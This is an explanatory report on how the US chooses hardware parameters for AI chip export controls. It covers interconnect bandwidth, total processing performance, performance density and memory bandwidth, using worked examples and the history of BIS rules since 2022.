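# What makes a hardware parameter a good basis for AI chip export controls

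## What a control parameter does and which parts of a chip it can measure

Export controls require companies to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to AI chips, the processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), used to train and run AI models. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules, which mainly target China. Advanced AI chips have their own entry on the US control list, 3A090, which describes them in numbers. A control parameter is a measurable property that determines whether a chip needs a licence, such as the number of operations it performs per second. The threshold is the value at which the licence requirement begins.

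BIS has changed its parameters several times since 2022, in part because chip companies altered their products to fall just under the thresholds. A chip lawfully altered in this way is a compliant redesign.

### Why an export rule needs a number

The rules have largely military aims. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security set out to restrict China's access to advanced computing for military modernisation, including nuclear weapons development, and for intelligence and surveillance. In its 2023 document of the same title, the bureau added that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons.

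Nobody can tell from a chip what it will be used for, because the same GPU can train a model that predicts protein shapes or one that guides missiles. US officials also find it hard to establish a chip's end use in China, where the government works to remove the barriers between civilian research and the defence industry.

The United States also keeps a list of buyers it distrusts, the Entity List, but companies can restructure to avoid it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in 2020 and reportedly moved research teams and technology to Honor. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed its partnerships with American firms. A control based on the chip's specifications applies to every buyer in a country, and a seller can check a data sheet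 before the sale to see whether the chip is covered.

The seller has to be able to apply the test. One commenter on the 2022 rule warned that smaller firms would either break it unknowingly or "over-comply" and give up legitimate trade. BIS disagreed that only experts could follow the rule, but in 2023 it simplified the calculations for 3A090.

A control parameter is an indirect proxy for the ability to train and run powerful models. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, link training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, to risk in three steps. More training compute tends to lower a model's loss (its prediction error), lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Each link is imperfect, so they call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

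A chip parameter sits one link further back, because training compute is the product of a chip's speed, the number of chips and the time they run. Heim and Koessler's own example is Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU that performs at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. One A100 running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that rate ten thousand of them would need about a year to reach 10²⁶, the level at which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report a training run. (Real runs reach only part of the peak rate, so they take longer.)

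A threshold on the chip limits only its speed. A buyer can partly compensate by using more chips or more time, though this takes more electricity and networking. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks concern about this probably led to the lower compute threshold of 2023. In November 2026 BIS also limited the total compute of a data centre, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes.

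### The measurable parts of an AI chip

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists the specifications that indicate a chip's quality: operations per second, bandwidth to other chips, memory capacity and memory bandwidth. US rules have also used silicon area. For a regulator, an AI chip therefore has four parts worth measuring: its arithmetic units, memory, links to other chips and the silicon itself.

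A chip's arithmetic units do its calculations. Nearly all the work in an AI model is multiplying large matrices (grids of numbers), and a GPU has thousands of small units that each multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia added specialised units, called Tensor Cores, in 2017. The first generation multiplied two four-by-four matrices and added a third, performing 64 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle. Later generations handle larger matrices and shorter number formats, down to 4 bits. Shorter numbers are less precise, but the chip processes them faster and they need less silicon and memory. A count of operations therefore means little without the length of the numbers. Total processing performance (TPP), the main US measure of compute, multiplies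 the count by the length.

Memory holds the model and the data it is working on. The very fast memory on the same piece of silicon as the arithmetic units is too small for a large model, so the chip keeps fetching data from separate memory chips. Data-centre GPUs mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor in the same package. Gaming cards use a cheaper and slower kind. Memory capacity determines how large a model the chip can hold, and memory bandwidth determines how fast data reaches the arithmetic units. BIS gave both as reasons for controlling HBM stacks in their own right, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

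The links carry data between chips. The largest models need many chips at once, and those chips must continually exchange intermediate results. Nvidia's GPUs do this over NVLink, the company's own high-speed connection, or PCIe, the standard connection inside most computers. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which the links can carry data.

Silicon area limits how many arithmetic units a designer can fit on a chip, but unlike the other parts measured, it does no work itself. Manufacturing equipment limits the area of a single die (one piece of silicon), which is why Nvidia moved to packages with more than one die in its Blackwell generation of 2024. Area becomes informative when a regulator divides compute by it to get performance density. CSET interprets this ratio as a proxy for how advanced a chip is, because better designs and finer manufacturing get more operations out of each square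 millimetre.

### What the parts do in training, prefill and decode

During training, a developer feeds the model large batches of text split into tokens (words or fragments of words), compares its predictions with the text that actually follows, and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. The chip uses each weight it fetches from memory on thousands of tokens, so the arithmetic units are usually the busiest part. Memory must hold the weights, the corrections to them and a lot of intermediate data. The links between chips are also heavily used, because thousands of chips share one run and have to combine their corrections at every step.

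Inference, or running a trained model, has two phases that use the chip differently. In prefill, the chip reads the user's prompt, whose tokens are all available from the start, so it can process them in parallel and relies mainly on its arithmetic units, much as in training. In decode, the chip writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. For every new token, it must fetch the weights and a stored record of the conversation from memory again. It does very little arithmetic with each number it fetches, so the arithmetic units spend most of decode waiting for data. When a model is too large for a single chip, the links between chips also matter in both phases.

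Arithmetic intensity puts a figure on this difference. It is the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves from memory, and it belongs to the task more than to the chip. Together with two specifications of the chip, it sets an upper limit on speed:

attainable speed = min(peak compute, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

In the roofline model from computer architecture, a chip's performance is limited by how fast it can do arithmetic or how fast it can get data, whichever is slower. Extra capacity in the other goes unused.

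The tasks differ widely in intensity. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, and applying it to one token takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so decode for a single user has an intensity of about 1. If the chip handles 50 users together, it can use each fetched weight 50 times, and the intensity rises to about 50. Processing a 1,000-token prompt has an intensity of about 1,000. The higher-memory version of the A100 moves about 2 trillion bytes per second. Speeds in the table are in trillions of operations per second.

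| Task on one A100 | Operations per byte | Limit set by memory | Limit set by compute | Attainable speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, one user | 1 | 2 | 312 | 2 |
| Decode, 50 users together | 50 | 100 | 312 | 100 |
| Prefill, 1,000-token prompt | 1,000 | 2,000 | 312 | 312 |

With one user, the chip runs at under one per cent of its peak. A model of 30 billion weights occupies 60 billion bytes, which the A100 needs about 0.03 seconds to read, so that user gets at most some 33 tokens per second however fast the arithmetic units are. (The sums leave out the stored conversation, which adds memory traffic for each user and slows decode further.)

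If a regulator forces the designer to halve the chip's peak compute, prefill runs at half its previous speed and both decode cases are unaffected. If the regulator halves memory bandwidth instead, decode runs at half speed and prefill is unaffected. Training behaves like prefill because it also has high arithmetic intensity. Much of the disagreement over control parameters arises because a limit on one part of the chip can leave a whole category of use unaffected.

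The formula describes a single chip. In a cluster, the links between chips also limit performance, because a chip sits idle while it waits for results from its neighbours, whatever its own specifications. The balance between computing speed and memory also changes over time. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit computing speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took 3.29 to 3.41 years to double. As computing speed grows faster than memory bandwidth, a task needs a higher arithmetic intensity to keep the chip busy, and more tasks end up waiting for memory.

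### Four properties of a good parameter

Four properties help in choosing among the candidates:

- Measurability: an exporter, a regulator or a laboratory can establish the value before the sale, and they all arrive at the same figure.
- Resistance to compliant redesign: a designer who brings the chip under the threshold has to give up capability that matters.
- Correlation with performance: the value tracks how fast the chip trains and runs models.
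- Stability: a given value goes on meaning the same thing as chip architectures change.

The criteria for a good control parameter are adapted from two lists that assess other things. Heim and Koessler assess training compute as a trigger for regulating models and credit it with six features: it tracks risk, it is easy to measure, it is hard to circumvent, developers can estimate it before training, outsiders can verify it, and it rises with the developer's budget. Sastry and colleagues compare computing power as a whole with data, algorithms and talent, and find it easier to detect, withhold and quantify, with a more concentrated supply chain. They also point out that hardware measures and training compute measures serve different purposes, though a cluster's specifications indicate which training runs it could handle.

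Measurability carries over to chips most easily. Sastry and colleagues observe that chips can be counted and their specifications measured. Chips are in one respect easier to measure than training compute, for which Heim and Koessler concede that no standard method exists. The 2022 rule set a method for chips, which is to use the highest figure the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure.

The comparison is more awkward for circumvention. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer who uses less compute, with the same architecture and algorithm, gets a weaker model, which makes evasion self-defeating. They contrast this with a benchmark score, which a developer might lower without much effect on the model. A chip parameter can resemble either, and interconnect bandwidth turned out to be closer to the benchmark score. When Nvidia made the A800 for China, it cut the link speed of the A100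 from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, and CSET reports that BIS came to believe such chips could offer "nearly comparable" capability for training.

Correlating with performance is a narrower requirement than tracking risk. Whether faster training leads to more dangerous models matters for the whole policy, but the answer doesn't depend on which parameter BIS picks. The narrower requirement is harder to meet, though. Heim and Koessler list having a single dimension as an advantage of training compute, but the performance of a chip that must handle training, prefill and decode has more than one.

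Neither list includes stability by name. Heim and Koessler come closest when they say that training compute is durable, whereas capability benchmarks quickly go out of date, and advise revising thresholds as algorithms improve. Sastry and colleagues similarly recommend that governments periodically revisit the technologies they control. The remaining features on the two lists, such as a concentrated supply chain, apply to AI chips in general, so they give no reason to prefer one parameter over another.

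Heim and Koessler also expect a trade-off between ease of measurement and closeness to the risk, and they recommend pairing crude proxies with light, reversible obligations, which export rules have mostly not done. Their compute threshold is an initial filter. Crossing it should lead to notification and further tests, and the results should determine what happens next. A chip that crosses the 3A090 threshold also gets further review, through a licence application. But under the 2022 rule, BIS reviewed most of these applications with a presumption of denial, so crossing the threshold came close to determining the outcome by itself.

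### Two ways for a threshold to go wrong

Heim and Koessler note that a high threshold tends to be underinclusive, missing capable chips, and a low one overinclusive, catching harmless ones. Missing a capable chip defeats the purpose of the rule, while catching a harmless one delays or prevents a sale and adds paperwork for a product that nobody meant to control.

Both errors appeared in the first year. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it reached the thresholds for both interconnect bandwidth and compute. A designer could therefore avoid the rule by keeping a chip below either threshold, and would naturally choose whichever option reduced performance less. Nvidia limited interconnect bandwidth, and capable chips went on sale in China.

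The obvious fix was to drop the interconnect condition and lower the compute threshold. According to CSET's reconstruction, officials probably wanted to lower it from 4,800 to 1,600, but that threshold alone would have caught discontinued data-centre chips and consumer gaming chips, which the government did not want to control. BIS therefore combined the lower threshold with performance density, which separates newer, more efficient chips from old ones, and also considered whether the company had designed or marketed the chip for data centres. The new rule still overreached somewhat, since Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming chip, needed an expedited licence for China.

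Raising or lowering a threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a parameter, or a combination of parameters, that separates the two groups of chips more cleanly. The search for one explains much of the sequence below.

### US control parameters since 2022

- October 2022: interconnect bandwidth of at least 600 GB/s together with a compute score of at least 4,800.
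- October 2023: TPP and performance density, without interconnect bandwidth.
- December 2024: memory bandwidth per square millimetre, for HBM stacks.
- April 2025: a licence requirement for Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market with high memory bandwidth.
- January 2026: TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, as limits for case-by-case review of exports to China, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).
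- November 2026: aggregate TPP (the sum over all chips) above 12,000,000, for data centres that serve companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries.

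## The case for controlling interconnect bandwidth

Interconnect bandwidth had its largest role in the October 2022 rule, as one half of the paired test. BIS dropped the bandwidth criterion a year later, but the argument for it was serious, and part of that argument still holds.

### The October 2022 test

The Bureau of Industry and Security began entry 3A090 with integrated circuits whose "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate over all inputs and outputs" was 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. "Bidirectional" means that the rate includes both the data a chip sends and the data it receives, so a chip at the threshold sends only 300 GB/s. The rate covers traffic "to or from integrated circuits other than volatile memories", which excludes the connection between a chip and its own HBM. The entry also applies to chips that "have or are programmable to have" such a rate, so a seller could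 not avoid the control by disabling links that the buyer could re-enable.

A chip with links this fast needed a licence if it also met "any of the following" conditions on compute:

- Its digital processors reach 4,800, counted as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation.
- Its other digital units, such as multiply-and-add units, reach 4,800 on the same count.
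- Its analog units reach 4,800, counted as trillions of operations per second multiplied by 8.
- Its units of all these kinds reach 4,800 together.

For an ordinary GPU, the compute threshold of 4,800 comes to 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. Nvidia's A100 only just met both the bandwidth and compute thresholds, with links of 600 GB/s and a compute score of 4,992 (312 × 16). Government sources told the Washington think tank CSIS that officials knew the thresholds would stop the A100 and the coming H100. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* recounts that officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the much slower V100 of 2017.

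BIS required both high compute performance and high interconnect bandwidth because either condition alone would have caught products it did not want to control. A fast graphics chip in a games console can have a high compute score. According to CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, the interconnect condition was an attempt to spare such chips and catch only those designed for networking in data centres and supercomputers. A bandwidth condition alone would have caught the chips in network switches, which move a lot of data but do little computation. BIS later confirmed that it had never meant to cover routers and switches.

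A lower-tier entry in the same rule, 3A991, restricts sales to Iran, Syria and North Korea and has a test that more chips meet. It covers any chip that performs at least 8 trillion operations per second or has links that carry at least 150 GB/s. BIS therefore had a much lower bandwidth figure available when it chose 600 GB/s for China.

### Why a limit on links might work

Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips working together, so a fast chip that cannot be linked to others is of little use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls high-bandwidth links essential to frontier training with current techniques.

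Limiting interconnect bandwidth also counters the usual way around a limit on compute, which is to buy more chips. When more chips share the same calculation, each has less arithmetic to do but roughly as much data to exchange, so with slow links they spend a growing share of their time waiting for data. This makes a bandwidth limit attractive to a regulator who is particularly worried about large clusters.

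Limiting interconnect bandwidth would hardly affect most other customers. Someone who renders film scenes or runs a small language model on one GPU sends little data to other chips. Large models are a partial exception because they need several chips even to answer a question. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that inference for them may be very slow without fast links. But training usually uses thousands of chips, so a limit could allow fast links within groups of about a hundred and still obstruct large training runs.

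### What slower links cost in a worked example

Suppose eight H100s split every layer of a language model. The model represents each token as 8,192 numbers (its hidden size), and the chips process 8,192 tokens at a time, using two bytes per number. Each chip holds an eighth of each layer's weights, so it can calculate only part of the layer's result. Before they continue, the chips must combine their parts in an all-reduce, an operation that adds together the arrays from all the chips and gives every chip the sum.

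Here the array has 8,192 × 8,192 numbers and takes up 134 MB. In a common method, the chips form a ring and cut the array into eight pieces. They pass pieces round the ring for seven steps, adding as they go, and then for seven more steps to hand out the finished sums. Each chip sends one piece per step, or fourteen eighths of the array in all:

2 × 7/8 × 134 MB ≈ 235 MB

The H100's links total 900 GB/s, or 450 GB/s each way, so one all-reduce takes 0.52 milliseconds. At 200 GB/s each way, the same all-reduce takes 1.17 milliseconds.

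A standard layer needs two of these exchanges on the forward pass, when the model makes its predictions. The layer has about 12 × 8,192², or 805 million, weights, and each weight takes two operations per token, so the whole batch takes 1.3 × 10¹³ operations. For comparison, eight H100s would do this arithmetic in about 1.7 milliseconds if each ran at its peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

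| Link speed, both directions | Each way | One all-reduce | Two all-reduces | Two all-reduces plus arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 GB/s | 450 GB/s | 0.52 ms | 1.04 ms | 2.7 ms |
| 600 GB/s | 300 GB/s | 0.78 ms | 1.57 ms | 3.2 ms |
| 400 GB/s | 200 GB/s | 1.17 ms | 2.35 ms | 4.0 ms |
| 150 GB/s | 75 GB/s | 3.13 ms | 6.26 ms | 7.9 ms |

The forward pass through a layer takes 48 per cent longer with links of 400 GB/s than with links of 900 GB/s. Training also has a backward pass, which calculates the corrections to the weights and needs about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass and two more all-reduces. Over both passes, the slowdown falls to 37 per cent.

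That is close to a worst case, because the example assumes that the chips stop calculating whenever they exchange data. Engineers try to avoid this. They can split the batch in two, for instance, and calculate on one half while the results of the other half are in transit. Over both passes, the slower links need 4.7 milliseconds for their exchanges and the arithmetic takes 5.0. With perfect overlap the exchanges would fit entirely inside the arithmetic, and the cut from 900 to 400 GB/s would cost nothing. Real software falls somewhere in between. (Real chips also calculate below their peak rate, which leaves more time to hide the exchanges, though links fall short of their rated speed too.)

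The example also assumes one way of splitting the model. If four chips share each layer instead of eight, each does twice the arithmetic and sends slightly less data, and the penalty without any overlap drops from 37 to 19 per cent, but each chip must hold twice as many weights. Each chip could instead hold several whole layers and pass on its results only after finishing them all, but then some chips would sit idle at the start and end of each batch.

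For the forward pass, the balance between the two kinds of work comes down to one line, where n is the number of chips sharing a layer and link speed is measured each way:

exchange time ÷ arithmetic time = (n − 1) × peak compute ÷ (3 × hidden size × link speed)

The ratio of communication time to computation time doesn't depend on the number of tokens, because both times grow in proportion to it. The ratio is higher for faster chips, so a given limit on interconnect bandwidth slows them more, which is useful to a regulator. But doubling a model's hidden size halves the ratio, so the limit has less effect on wider models. This is a drawback because frontier developers are the most likely to train very wide models.

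### Why BIS dropped the test

Nvidia answered the 2022 rule with the A800 and H800, which had slower links than the A100 and H100 but kept their AI computing speed. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) revised the rule a year later, it said it had learned from press reports, public comments and the intelligence agencies that "certain additional ICs could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the chips it already controlled.

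The sentence mentions neither a product nor the interconnect condition, but BIS deleted the whole paragraph containing the 600 GB/s figure and replaced it with one based on TPP and performance density, which leaves little doubt about what it had in mind. But when a commenter asked for a definition of the transfer rate, BIS replied in the same document that it "retains this parameter" in the revised entry, even though the parameter no longer appears there.

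Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, judged the chips similarly in *Wafer Wars*, writing that companies could reduce bandwidth slightly and keep nearly identical performance in actual AI applications. The worked example shows how that could be true even though the links were less than half as fast. Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* described the 2022 limits more favourably, as a constraint on supercomputers and large deployments that left the performance of individual processors alone. That is roughly what BIS had wanted. But BIS's own finding was about training, where slow links should have hurt most, so it counts heavily against the test as BIS had set it.

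Officials had also misjudged how quickly Nvidia could respond. CSIS's government sources said they had assumed that a chip above one threshold and below the other would take several years to develop, as new chips usually do. They did not know that Nvidia could alter finished chips. Chipmakers build in tiny electrical fuses so that they can disable defective parts and still sell the chip, and industry sources told CSIS that Nvidia blew such fuses on A100s to slow their links. Former officials told CSIS that the problem was clear inside the government by December 2022. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), from the US policy research organisation RAND, says the problem was recognised even earlier, a month after the rule, and blames much of the damage on the delay in correcting it. RAND argues that gaps in the early rules don't show that export controls cannot work.

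Without the interconnect condition, BIS needed another way to avoid restricting gaming chips, so it asked whether the designer had intended a chip for data centres. According to CSET, a socket for high-bandwidth connections is one of the features that can show this intent. Fast links therefore still count as evidence of a chip's purpose, but there is no set bandwidth threshold.

### Was the threshold at fault, or the parameter?

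CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* criticizes the parameter most directly, concluding that BIS "overemphasized interconnect speed as a key chokepoint" and failed to see how easily companies could get around it. It suggests that manufacturers could understate the speed of their links or sell chips whose link speed the buyer could raise later. The rule should have blocked the second method, since it covered any chip "programmable to have" the higher rate. Nvidia used neither method with the A800, whose links really were slower, but not by enough to matter much. That is a problem with the 600 threshold at least as much as with interconnect bandwidth as a parameter.

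BIS had set the threshold at the A100's link speed of 600 GB/s, so any reduction would exempt that chip from the rule. In the example, an H100 cut to just under 600 GB/s would lose about 15 per cent over both passes, even with no overlap. Patel and colleagues wrote that closing the loophole meant removing the bandwidth limit completely, but a threshold of 400 GB/s would also have caught the A800. Buyers would then have received a somewhat slower chip, and the same dispute would have arisen over the next redesign.

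A threshold of 150 GB/s, the figure in the lower-tier entry, would have been much more restrictive. In the example, the exchanges over both passes would take 12.5 milliseconds and the arithmetic 5.0, so even with perfect overlap, training would run at about 40 per cent of its previous speed. Engineers could avoid most of this slowdown by splitting each layer across four chips instead of eight. The exchanges would then take 10.7 milliseconds and the arithmetic 10.0, so with perfect overlap the exchanges would add very little delay. This would require more memory on each chip and better software than anyone is likely to have, but it means that even a drastic cut in bandwidth would not guarantee a large slowdown.

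BIS also could not have set the threshold much lower. A graphics card's PCIe 5.0 connection carries about 128 GB/s, counting both directions. A threshold below that would begin to cover fast cards meant for single machines, which the interconnect condition was supposed to exempt.

Another possible defence is that the test mainly restricted the wrong links. In a typical H100 cluster, NVLink connects the eight chips inside a server, and a separate network connects the servers. The network gives each chip only about 50 GB/s in each direction. A 600 GB/s limit on a chip's total bandwidth therefore mostly affects NVLink, and a designer can comply by slowing NVLink and leaving the network unchanged. The buyer can still connect thousands of chips, and clusters of that size were the reason for the limit.

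Researchers have since proposed limits on the larger network, though mostly for verifying agreements between countries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes "pods", small groups of chips with fast links to each other and very slow links to everything else. The slow links would carry the short inputs and outputs of inference but make a large training run take perhaps a hundred times as long. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* proposes a more flexible cap on the number of connected chips or their total bandwidth, which could be adjusted to what each owner is allowed to do.

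These proposals support the idea that links between chips are a good place to intervene, but they give less support to a control based on the bandwidth listed on a data sheet. A data centre that accepts inspection can show how it has wired its chips. An exporter can't count on that from a buyer in China, so the chip itself would have to block connections outside its pod. BIS was interested in such a mechanism even as it abandoned the 600 GB/s test. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a 2024 survey, quotes the agency's request for ways to stop controlled chips "from being used in conjunction with large numbers of other such items". The survey also records considerable disagreement over whether such methods would work, because of worries about confidentiality and circumvention.

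### Supercomputers built from weaker chips

In 2022, BIS was concerned about supercomputers as well as AI models. It worried that China used supercomputers for calculations in designing and testing nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. The same reasoning for controlling bandwidth applies to supercomputers, since they also consist of many processors joined by fast links. But the paired test left a gap, because a chip with a compute score below 4,800 needed no licence under 3A090, however fast its links were. Patel and colleagues point out that a designer could build an AI supercomputer from chips that each stay under the compute threshold, provided they are joined by high-bandwidth links.

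BIS tried to close this gap with performance density. Export Compliance Daily quotes an official who said the new measure was meant to stop buyers from taking smaller chips and trying to "string them together" for similar performance. The measure did not limit the links between chips. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had far less compute than the H100 but the same 900 GB/s of interconnect bandwidth.

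A separate rule restricts the use of chips in Chinese supercomputers above a certain size, whatever the chips' specifications. *The H20 Problem*, by the Washington think tank IFP, argues that Chinese companies have probably broken this rule. It reports that Tencent, the Chinese internet company, had already installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model, and it considers DeepSeek's cluster for training its V3 model likely to have been in breach too. Exports of more than 1.3 million H20s were pending when IFP was writing, and it expected many of them to end up in supercomputers covered by the rule.

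If IFP is right, a rule about how chips are used is hard to enforce once they have arrived, whereas a permanent limit on a chip's link speed applies wherever the chip goes. This is an argument for requiring a licence for chips with fast links even when their compute is modest, with an exemption for network equipment. Designers could then no longer avoid the requirement by cutting compute and keeping the links fast. The United States moved partway toward this in April 2025, when its licence letters to Nvidia named interconnect bandwidth alongside memory bandwidth.

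## The case for controlling compute throughput and performance density

In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed condition from entry 3A090 and based the entry on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, which is TPP per square millimetre of silicon. Every version of 3A090 since 2022 has included a test of compute. The basic case for this test is that training a model takes a certain number of operations, and a chip with a lower TPP performs fewer of them per second.

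### How to calculate TPP

Commenters on the 2022 rule had complained that the industry had no agreed definition of an "operation". The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore based the new score on one kind of calculation, the multiply-accumulate (D = A × B + C), which a chip repeats over and over when it multiplies matrices:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. The formula includes the 2 because the industry counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS usually matches the speed on the data sheet. The bit length is that of A or B, whichever is longer. Chips often keep the running total in a longer format to limit rounding errors, but this doesn't raise the score.

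Nvidia's A100 has 432 Tensor Cores. Each performs 256 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle on 16-bit numbers, and the clock runs at up to 1.41 billion cycles per second. The score follows in three steps:

- 432 × 256 × 1.41 billion ≈ 156 trillion multiply-accumulates per second
- 2 × 156 = 312 trillion operations per second
- 312 × 16 = 4,992

The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 989 × 16, or 15,800. *All In* (Goujon and Kleinhans, 2023), an analysis for the research firm Rhodium Group, gives the more exact figure of 15,832, just over three times the A100's score.

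BIS uses the chip's theoretical peak speed, even if the chip runs slower in practice. If a chip supports several number lengths, the highest score counts. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that since 2020, Nvidia's Tensor Cores have been able to skip zeros in matrices where at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. This doubles the advertised speed, and the A100 would score 9,984 if BIS counted the doubled speed. But many models don't have zeros in the right places, so BIS counts only the speed on dense matrices. Finally, the exporter adds up the scores of all the processing units on the chip.

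### Why the formula includes bit length

A chip usually runs twice as fast on numbers half as long. The circuits that feed its arithmetic units carry a fixed number of bits per cycle, enough for one 16-bit number or two 8-bit ones. A count of operations per second would therefore double when the precision halved, even though the hardware was the same. Multiplying that count by the bit length cancels the doubling.

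| Number length on the A100 | Trillion operations per second | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 312 | 4,992 |
| 8 bits | 624 | 4,992 |
| 4 bits | 1,248 | 4,992 |

TPP also prevents an easy redesign. If BIS had instead set a limit of 600 trillion operations per second at any precision, the A100 would have exceeded it at 8 bits, and Nvidia could have complied by disabling the 8-bit and 4-bit modes. The chip would still have trained models in 16-bit numbers as well as before. Under TPP, the same change would not bring the chip below the limit, because its 16-bit mode alone scores 4,992.

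The score stays the same across bit lengths only if halving the length doubles the speed. On 64-bit numbers, which scientists need for physical simulations, the A100 performs 19.5 trillion operations per second, so its score is only 1,248. Using the highest score across bit lengths avoids understating a chip's performance because some of its modes are slower.

### Which silicon counts towards density

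Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. That area includes all of the package's logic dies that use non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface instead of lying flat. Leading manufacturers adopted these transistors at around the 16- and 14-nanometre generations.

The definition excludes memory dies, so adding HBM to a package doesn't change its density. It also excludes logic dies with older flat transistors, which prevents a designer from lowering the density by adding a large piece of cheap, old silicon. But the whole area of an eligible die counts, even if the designer has switched off part of it, so disabling arithmetic units lowers the density as well as the TPP.

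Goujon and Kleinhans give the A100's die area as 826 square millimetres, so its performance density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or 6.04. They give the H100's density as 19.45, which implies a die of about 814 square millimetres. Nvidia had therefore tripled the compute on a die of almost the same size.

### The October 2023 tiers

BIS used the two numbers to define an upper and a lower tier. A chip belongs to a tier if it meets either of the tier's two tests.

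| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a), first test | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper (3A090.a), second test | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower (3A090.b), first test | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Lower (3A090.b), second test | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

A seller needed a licence to export a data-centre chip in the upper tier, and BIS would refuse licences for China by default. A seller could export a lower-tier chip after notifying BIS if the government did not object within 25 days. BIS thought that a developer with enough money could still train large AI systems on lower-tier chips. A chip not designed or marketed for data centres fell outside both tiers if its TPP was below 4,800. At 4,800 or above, its seller could use the notification procedure.

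The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a correction to the entry published in February of that year, kept all of the thresholds unchanged.

Goujon and Kleinhans calculated both numbers for chips already on the market. The tiers sort those chips as follows:

| Chip | TPP | Density | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
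| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 19.45 | Upper |
| AMD MI250 | 5,792 | 3.76 | Upper |
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 4,992 | 6.04 | Upper |
| Google TPU v4 | 4,400 | 7.81 | Upper |
| Nvidia L40 | 2,896 | 4.76 | Lower |
| Nvidia V100 | 2,000 | 2.45 | Neither |
| Google TPU v3 | 1,968 | 3.04 | Neither |

The A800 scores the same as the A100 because the rules no longer consider its slower links. Google's TPU v4 is 8 per cent below the TPP threshold of 4,800 and is in the upper tier only because of its density. The V100 and TPU v3 both exceed a TPP of 1,600, but their low density keeps them exempt. AMD's MI250 is a reason to keep a test based on TPP alone. It is faster than the A100, but it spreads its compute over so much silicon that its density is well below 5.92.

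Goujon and Kleinhans point out that 5.92 is just below the A100's density. BIS again based its threshold on the A100, as it had with the 600 GB/s limit for links, and a small cut would again loosen the restrictions on the chip. If Nvidia reduced the A100's TPP by 4 per cent, to just under 4,800, the chip's density would fall to 5.81 and it would move to the lower tier. This time, though, the seller would still have to notify BIS, which could object to the sale.

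### How much silicon an exempt chip needs

A designer can avoid both tiers by making the chip slower or larger. Dividing a data-centre chip's TPP by the density limit gives the minimum area it needs to stay outside them.

| TPP | Density must be below | Area must be more than |
|---|---|---|
| Just under 1,600 | No limit | No minimum |
| 1,600 | 3.2 | 500 mm² |
| Just under 2,400 | 3.2 | 750 mm² |
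| 2,400 | 1.6 | 1,500 mm² |
| Just under 4,800 | 1.6 | 3,000 mm² |
| 4,800 or more | Never exempt | Never exempt |

A standard lithography machine, which prints circuits onto silicon, exposes a field of 26 by 33 millimetres, so a die can be at most 858 square millimetres. An uncontrolled chip with a TPP just under 2,400 can therefore fit on one large die. At 2,400, the minimum area needed to avoid the controls doubles, so the designer needs two dies. Just under 4,800, the chip needs at least four.

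In practice this makes a TPP of 2,400 the ceiling for an exempt single-die chip, and Nvidia later designed the H20 to fit just below it. An H100 die would have to lose about 85 per cent of its compute to qualify. Del Sozzo and colleagues name the L2, L20 and H20 as the fastest chips Nvidia could export under these tiers, and all three are below 2,400.

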